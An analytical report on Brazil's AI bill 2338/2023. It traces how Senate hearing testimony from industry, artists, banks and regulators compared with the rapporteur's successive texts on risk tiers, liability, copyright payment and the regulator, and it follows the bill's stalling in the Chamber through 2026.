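Companies repeatedly said that small firms could not afford to comply with the bill. Costa-Ribeiro claimed that an engineer would have to spend at least 30% of their time at work explaining what the company was doing, but gave no source. Rodrigo Scotti of the Brazilian AI association (Abria) cited an ITS count of 69 obligations in the Brazilian text and 39 in the European one. Such a count gives a short notice to users the same weight as a full impact assessment, so it cannot show which law would cost more to comply with. Jefferson Gomes said the bill would block all the industrial projects on his slide, but did not identify which rule would block them.

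Guedes cited a European Commission study that estimated only 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. The estimated additional cost for these systems was almost nothing in sectors that already had similar duties and 5% to 10% elsewhere. However, these estimates were for a different law, and Brazil's open list of high-risk systems could grow.

On 3 July Igor Luna of camara-e.net, an association of digital businesses, asked how many companies in Brazil developed AI or depended on it, what compliance would cost them, and whether the regulator could cope. He thought the committee needed these answers before going further, and he was right that neither side had supplied them. He also cited Stanford University figures showing that Brazil had gained 15 AI start-ups the previous year, against 45 in India and 897 in the United States. These were less informative about the bill, because the gap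 existed before Brazil had any such law. Luna also objected that companies could be penalised for the same act under the AI law, the data protection law and the consumer code.

Start-ups did not all agree on regulation. Cristian Rocha of Munai, which makes AI for hospitals, fully supported it because clear rules would make it safer to innovate and could attract investment. Anvisa already required detailed risk assessments for much of the software in his field, so the bill would add fewer requirements for him than for someone in an unregulated business. He wanted the next stages to bring more public support for research and Brazilian companies. About 70% of the computer science students who graduated with him had left to work abroad.

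The banks were also fairly content with the draft. Ivo Mósca of Febraban said that 96% of banks used AI and that it had cut the time to build a credit model from weeks to minutes. He praised the draft for shortening the high-risk list and wanted the central bank to keep full power over banks, including the power to punish them. The day before, Guedes had asked for credit scoring to be returned to that list, because automated scoring can discriminate and people need credit to exercise many other rights. Mósca said that AI helps banks distinguish borrowers who will not repay from those who might. A model that is accurate on average can still treat some groups unfairly, and an impact assessment would look for this.

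### Social media feeds

The high-risk list also included systems that select and distribute content on a large scale to keep people on a platform longer. França said this would bring ordinary social media feeds under the AI regulators and affect freedom of expression. Luna complained that the list put film and music recommendations in the same tier as critical infrastructure. Ana Cecília Oliveira of Google Brasil said YouTube received about 500 hours of video a minute and needed machine learning to find harmful material. It had removed more than 20 million videos in 2023.

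Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders defended the clause. He said that search engines and social networks supply about two thirds of the traffic to online news sites, and that their owners can favour sensational content because it earns more from advertising. He also supported the draft's references to the "integrity of information", which Pontes feared would let a few people decide what was true. Gomes said on 2 July that the bill should not get mixed up with elections or freedom of expression.

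### Consent, payment and voices

The creative sector had its main chance to speak on 3 July. Marisa Monte spoke for people across the arts and said she would send the rapporteur proposed edits on transparency, responsibility, payment and sector regulation. Roberto Frejat said AI companies had already processed much of Brazil's cultural heritage without telling or asking the authors, and should account for that past use as well as seek permission in future. He wanted fair payment and considered the draft's two-year tolerance for experiments far too long for generative AI. He also wanted the Ministry of Culture to have the final say on copyright, arguing that many members of a mixed council would know nothing about it.

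Andrea Viviana Taubman, president of the association of children's writers and illustrators, asked for compulsory payment even when a company used a work only for training, with penalties for companies that did not pay. She recalled someone telling the committee that artists' works were like a petrol station for AI, and asked who would fill a tank without the owner's consent and drive off without paying. She was probably thinking of Costa-Ribeiro, but he had compared a petrol station to the large companies' AI models, which start-ups like his use to build their products. Her question still applied to the companies that train those models.

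Fábio Azevedo of Dublar, the dubbing artists' association, said online companies were already cloning actors' voices and selling them. The artists had persuaded most of the large distributors to accept contract clauses on transparency and payment when recordings feed an AI system. Other companies had refused to negotiate, so he did not believe the industry could regulate itself. The clauses also did not bind the firms selling cloned voices, which had no reason to accept them. Azevedo wanted the law to classify generative systems used in cultural production as risky. He warned that blind people and children still learning to read would be among the first to notice dubbing that lacked Brazilian speech and vocabulary.

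Google's Oliveira compared AI training to human learning and warned that costly obligations could leave models without Brazilian culture and regional language. She recommended the more permissive laws of Japan and Singapore. Two days earlier, França had said that 80% of the training text for the first version of ChatGPT came from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages, and that he could not see how a developer would list every protected work in it. He preferred the rule in Bill 21/2020, which allowed training on protected works if it did not interfere with their normal commercial use.

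Luna argued that the draft would not get artists paid, because developers would avoid any work that might be protected. They could not know in advance which works were protected or what they would cost, he said, and might use only a few seconds of each. This is a serious objection to compulsory payment but a weaker one to requiring consent, since an artist who wants to keep a work out of a model would be satisfied if developers avoided it. Luna also listed the United States among the countries that had allowed training on any public information, whereas França had more cautiously described the American position as depending on court decisions about fair use.

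Gomes found it odd that companies could not identify the works they used, yet advertised products that could process everything in thirty seconds. His reply was only partly fair, because a program can search a text quickly without knowing who owns it. The government sided with the artists on payment. Samara Castro, from the presidency's communications secretariat, said the bill should guarantee professional creators payment in proportion to their contribution.

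### The hearing after the last one

Viana had said the July series would be the last. But in September the bill was still before the committee, and two of Pontes's five hearings had not taken place. This is probably the only reason the fourth was held, on 4 September, under the same request. Pontes gave no other reason when he opened the session (Senado Federal, *22ª*, 2024). Viana was absent, according to the Senado Federal minutes.

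Pontes again recommended his amendment, which would create a table scoring the probability and impact of each risk from 1 to 5. A committee drawn from regulators, companies, academia and civil society would revise the table periodically. His five guests included two from Washington: Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership. The others were the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado, Ronaldo Lemos of ITS and Christina Aires Dias of CNI. The guests included no artists or trade unions.

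Lang wanted the committee to delete the two articles on individual rights and rely on companies' duties for high-risk systems. She argued that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour the rights, and that some rights might not be technically workable. Her proposal would have removed much of what Laura Schertel Mendes had defended in October. A person harmed by a decision would have had no right under this law to demand an explanation, and would have had to rely more on the company's compliance and on the regulator.

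Lang approved of a newer clause that took systems off the high-risk list if they did not determine the outcome of a decision, and she wanted it to go further. She thought the duties for general-purpose AI should fall on the most advanced models, since the draft's definition also covered many harmless systems built for other uses. She added that developers cannot foresee everything their customers will do with a model.

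Prado thought the draft had copied Europe's obligations without some of its exceptions. He wanted exemptions for open-source systems and for testing. Meira Júnior had welcomed the draft's separate treatment of research, but Prado read the text as allowing penalties for errors during tests, when developers are supposed to find them. On copyright, he wanted developers to be free to analyse lawfully available works, with conditions to protect the works' owners. He said that search engines might never have developed under rules as strict as the draft's. The comparison only partly supports his case, because search engines usually send readers to the original page, and Romeu had complained in July that chatbots could take those readers away.

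## What the testimony changed in the rapporteur's texts

Eduardo Gomes produced seven versions of the bill between April and December 2024. Their order matters because a witness cannot have caused a clause that was already in the text. Most of the dates below come from the Senate's log of the bill's progress, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). The early June date comes from the Senado Federal transcript of the 11 June plenary debate, in which a speaker said that Gomes had presented his report the week before.

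| Date | Text or decision |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Bill 2338 as introduced |
| After the 2023 hearings | Pontes's Amendment 1, a complete alternative |
| 24 April 2024 | Gomes's preliminary substitute text |
| First week of June | His first formal report and text, covering six amendments |
| 18 June | Revised text, covering 55 amendments |
| 4 July | Revised text, the day after the last July hearing |
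| 9 July | The committee postpones its vote |
| 28 November | Revised text |
| 3 December | Revised text; the committee postpones its vote again |
| 5 December | Final revision, which the committee approves |
| 10 December | The Senate passes the bill |

Senator Pontes said that Amendment 1 resulted from the 2023 hearings. It would have committed federal money to training and research, scored risk by probability and impact, created a national AI council, and let the government choose the regulator later. Gomes accepted only its general principles, so few of the bill's rules came from the one text that a senator openly based on the testimony.

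### The paper trail

In his June report, Gomes thanks about thirty organisations. Many of them had testified, including the ANPD, Anatel, Brasscom and Febraban, but he does not say whether they persuaded him in a hearing, a meeting or a letter. When he explains a change, he usually credits another bill or a senator's amendment. For example, Marcelo Finger had called for more work on watermarks in October 2023, but Gomes credits the June text's requirement that AI-generated content carry an identifying mark to an amendment by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso.

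Viana came closest to crediting the hearings. According to Senado Federal's *20ª* (2024), he introduced the text of 4 July as a response to points raised since the previous week, including in the public hearings, but he did not say which points. By then Gomes had accepted twelve more amendments, in whole or in part, than on 18 June. Cardoso filed three of the twelve on 3 July, and Gomes read out his revised text the next morning. That speed suggests the two senators had settled the matter privately.

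For most changes, then, the best available evidence is a match between what a witness asked for and what Gomes later wrote.

### The risk lists

The original bill let the authority update the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Viana proposed deleting this power, but Gomes refused because new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate. Under the June text, the SIA had to consult the public and study the effects of a new rule before adding high-risk uses.

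Business witnesses wanted a narrower list and less discretion for regulators, and they got part of this. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records how Gomes explained the final text on 5 December. He kept the list open, arguing that a closed one would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses nobody had foreseen. But he strengthened the regulators' duty to give reasons for each addition, partly accepting an amendment that Senator Mecias de Jesus had filed three days earlier.

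Ana Bialer asked on 1 July for exemptions like Europe's. But the early June text already excluded intermediate technologies that do not influence or determine a decision, so that clause cannot have come from the July hearings.

Mateus Costa-Ribeiro's complaint had a better outcome. The preliminary assessment he objected to was compulsory in June but only good practice by December. Gomes also partly accepted ten amendments against "excessive" requirements for algorithmic impact assessments. Five were by Pontes, who had chaired the hearing where Costa-Ribeiro spoke. A witness's complaint could easily have reached the text through a senator's amendment. However, Pontes had wanted a lighter law since 2023 and may have filed his amendments before the July witnesses spoke.

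Gomes's June report says that credit scoring undeniably has serious consequences and must stay in the high-risk tier, but its high-risk list does not mention credit scoring. The list does cover access to essential private services, which might include some loans. This explains how Febraban could praise the shorter list in July while Paula Guedes asked for credit scoring to be put back.

In October 2023, Marcela Mattiuzzo criticised the bill for giving people the same rights against every system. The June text gave everyone some basic rights, such as knowing that they were dealing with AI, but reserved explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects. This change closely fits her criticism, and her institute, Ibrac, is among the organisations Gomes thanked. In September, Courtney Lang asked the senators to delete the articles on individual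 rights. Gomes had not done so by December, when he was still adjusting the article on explanation and review.

### Live facial recognition

The ban on live facial recognition in the June text had four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other way to obtain proof;
- searches for victims or missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or safety;
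- people caught committing a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, provided the police told a judge immediately;
- recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants or other court orders.

Guedes and Bianca Berti wanted fewer exceptions for the police, while Patricia Peck wanted new ones for private security. Gomes mentions neither request in his account of the December changes, so he seems to have refused both. A group of campaigns including Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) had also sent him comments on the April text on 9 May, so the digital rights groups had a chance to persuade him in writing as well as in person.

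Gomes relaxed the rules for other biometric systems. In October 2023 Gustavo Zaniboni had complained that the bill treated unlocking a phone as high risk. The June list covered biometric systems that recognise emotions and excluded those that only confirm a particular person's identity. The exclusion matches Zaniboni's request, but Gomes credited an amendment by Viana. Gomes reasoned that widespread use had shown that biometric identification generally could not cause significant harm. He did not discuss Laura Schertel Mendes's evidence about the arrests of Black people.

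### Research and support for innovation

In October 2023, Juliano Maranhão had asked for flexible public procurement, public science funds and help with computing power. Under the June text, governments were to buy innovative products and finance equipment that small companies and research centres struggle to obtain. The text also amended the law on Brazil's national science fund to give priority to AI research. This is one of the closest matches between testimony and text. Gomes had other prompts, though. Cardoso had proposed public funding in an amendment, and ITS Rio (2024) had commented in May on research, start-ups and regulatory sandboxes.

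The law would exempt research, testing and development before a product reached the market, provided their purpose remained exclusively scientific. That condition supports Luis Fernando Prado's complaint in September that companies could still face penalties for errors during tests. In December, Gomes called the exemption broad enough and rejected an amendment to extend the law's exceptions.

The June text also settles the July disagreement over whether the ten-year rule was a guarantee or a duty to keep documents. Jean Paul Neumann correctly read it as requiring developers and suppliers of general-purpose and generative models to keep technical documentation available to the regulator for ten years.

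### Liability

The original bill made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable regardless of fault. The draft of 24 April still made liability depend on a system's risk, according to KLA Advogados' *Senate Commission Presents Substitute For Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). By early June Gomes had abandoned the separate liability regime. Consumer cases would instead fall under the consumer code and other cases under the civil code. He argued that both codes had already proved adequate for the many AI systems in everyday use.

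Loren Spíndola had made a similar argument in October 2023, and Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira had called the original rule too strict. They got much of what they wanted. But the civil code imposes liability without fault for inherently risky activities, and the June text required judges to consider a system's risk tier when applying that rule. If a victim could not reasonably prove that a company's conduct had caused the damage, a judge could also require the company to disprove it. The text therefore kept some of the protection of strict liability, which André Lucas Fernandes had defended, although strict liability was no longer automatic.

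The change came between the April and June texts, when no hearings took place and Gomes was reading written comments on his draft. Those comments are therefore a more likely immediate cause than testimony from the previous October.

Witnesses on both sides had also criticised the division between suppliers and operators. The June text distinguished between the developer of a system, the supplier that distributes it and the company that uses it. This partly addressed their criticism, although Gomes also wanted to align the bill with foreign laws, which make similar distinctions.

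### The regulator

In October 2023 Miriam Wimmer proposed a central authority, a permanent forum with the sector regulators and an advisory council. The early June text included the authority and the forum, but the government would still choose which body became the authority. The text of 18 June named the ANPD, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil*. The agency had publicly asked for the role eight months earlier.

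The June text's description of a "permanent forum" for communication with sector regulators is weaker evidence of Wimmer's influence than it looks, because the data protection law already uses almost the same phrase about the ANPD. The agency also worked with Gomes outside the hearings, and he thanked the presidency and the ministries for "indispensable" collaboration.

Pontes and the witnesses who preferred sector agencies also got some of what they wanted. These agencies would make the technical rules for their own industries, and the central authority would supervise only activities that had no regulator. Gomes made this division more explicit in December. The sectoral camp had not settled who would supervise hiring software, but under this division the ANPD presumably would. A federal mediation chamber, which neither Wimmer nor Pontes had suggested, would settle disputes between the central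 authority and a sector agency.

Industry asked for seats in the SIA through an amendment by Senator Laércio Oliveira. Gomes refused because the system was meant to coordinate public bodies, not represent interests.

### Copyright and payment

Creators made most of their gains before their main hearing. The record producers' association Pro-Música Brasil (2024) distributed an April 2024 letter in which music, film, publishing and press organisations asked the senators to put copyright protection into the bill. The draft of 24 April required companies to disclose which protected works they had used for training and let authors restrict that use.

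The early June text went further:

- Developers and users of AI had to disclose the protected works used in training.
- Research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives, libraries and schools could analyse works without permission if they had lawful access and no commercial purpose.
- Other rightsholders could forbid the use of their works, and AI companies could not retaliate against them in other services.
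- A supervised trial would set the payment that developers of commercial systems owed, taking account of their economic power, how much they used a work and whether the results competed with it.

Payment would go to rightsholders living in Brazil, or in countries that gave Brazilians equivalent protection. The bill already largely met the demand for compulsory payment that Andrea Viviana Taubman made a month later. It did less for the dubbing artists, because the clause on voices only required AI systems to respect existing personality rights. Felipe França had wanted a broad permission to train on protected works, like the one in Bill 21/2020, and did not get it.

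On 4 July Gomes praised the copyright negotiators for sitting down to make an agreement. In December he fully accepted one more copyright amendment and parts of seven others, to balance the interests of the sectors affected. Senator Marcos Rogério said interested groups had appealed to him and Gomes. Rogério agreed with protecting creators but wanted to do so by amending the copyright law, because two special laws on the same subject might conflict.

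At the committee's final meeting, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues presented a letter of support from dozens of artists, including Gilberto Gil and Caetano Veloso. Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, who had testified in July, also signed. Their testimony was one part of a longer campaign and probably did more to defend the payment rules than to create them.

### The bargain of December

Senators filed 49 amendments between 28 November and 3 December, almost three months after the last hearing. Gomes accepted 18 of them in whole or in part. The most important one removed social media feeds from the high-risk list. França and Igor Luna had asked for this in July, but the clause was still in the text at the end of November, so their testimony alone had not been enough to remove it.

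Gomes now called the clause too vague and a threat to freedom of expression. He also barred regulators from citing risks to "information integrity" as a reason to add new high-risk uses. Amendment 157, by Marcos Rogério, added a further safeguard against readings of the law that restrict speech. In his justification, Rogério argued that only a statute, not lower-level rules, could limit expression. Gomes did not accept this amendment with the others on 3 December, but he accepted it two days later.

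Brasil de Fato attributed the committee's approval on 5 December to a deal between the government and the opposition, for which Gomes removed several passages. The senators did not record individual votes, and Pontes was absent. On 10 December Gomes rejected the 31 amendments still pending in the full Senate, and the parties withdrew all their requests for separate votes on amendments. The bill passed with four senators recording their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

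Lobbying outside the hearings clearly influenced this last phase, but it is hard to say how much. In September, an opinion article in Correio Braziliense (2024) accused large technology companies of recruiting allies to portray the process as closed to participation. On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported the text of 28 November but warned of pressure from powerful industries. Both sources took a side in the dispute. Gomes had complained in July about people who settled a point with him and then reopened it elsewhere.

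The jurists also had unusual access. Gomes thanked Mendes along with the committee's advisers on 5 December, which suggests her influence went well beyond her October 2023 speech.

Workers had less success. Under the June text, regulators were to develop guidelines on job losses and collective bargaining, an idea that Gomes traced to amendments to an older bill. In December he rejected three amendments on labour protection and left the government to develop the policy. Senator Humberto Costa regretted that the text did not fully guarantee human review when software dismisses or rejects a worker. Data Privacy Brasil called the text a setback for workers' rights.

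### Where the 2026 dissertation goes wrong

A table in Ana Luíza Gomes's dissertation lists changes that it attributes to the hearings, but some of them came from other bills that the committee was considering at the same time. The rules for doctors and lawyers, for example, came from Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo's Bill 266/2024. Under that bill, using medical AI without a doctor's supervision would have counted as the illegal practice of medicine. The bar association would have regulated AI in legal work, and court decisions prepared with AI would have been void without a judge's review.

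The table also overstates what Gomes took from that bill. When he said he had "incorporated and expanded" it, he was referring to the stronger role for sector regulators. His June text contains none of the three rules, and the changes he read out in December did not add them. The Senate archived Bill 266 when it passed the general law.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and a special committee there held its own hearings that year. In October, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) sent the committee's advisers proposals to improve the drafting, including a long chapter on the SIA. The division of power between regulators was thus still under debate two years after Wimmer and Pontes had discussed it.

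Congress has repeatedly postponed the vote since then. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that any progress depended on prior talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the elections. In August PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described Ribeiro as still following the bill during the campaign.

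The columnist Leitão (2026) writes in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* that the bill was still stalled on 23 November, and he blames a group of deputies allied with the large platforms. He says the companies want to delay the vote as long as possible and then leave risk tiers and copyright to later regulation. His most concrete evidence is that Conselho Digital (França's organisation) and another association distributed letters to deputies opposing a separate bill on competition. If the Chamber changes the AI bill, the senators will have to consider it again.
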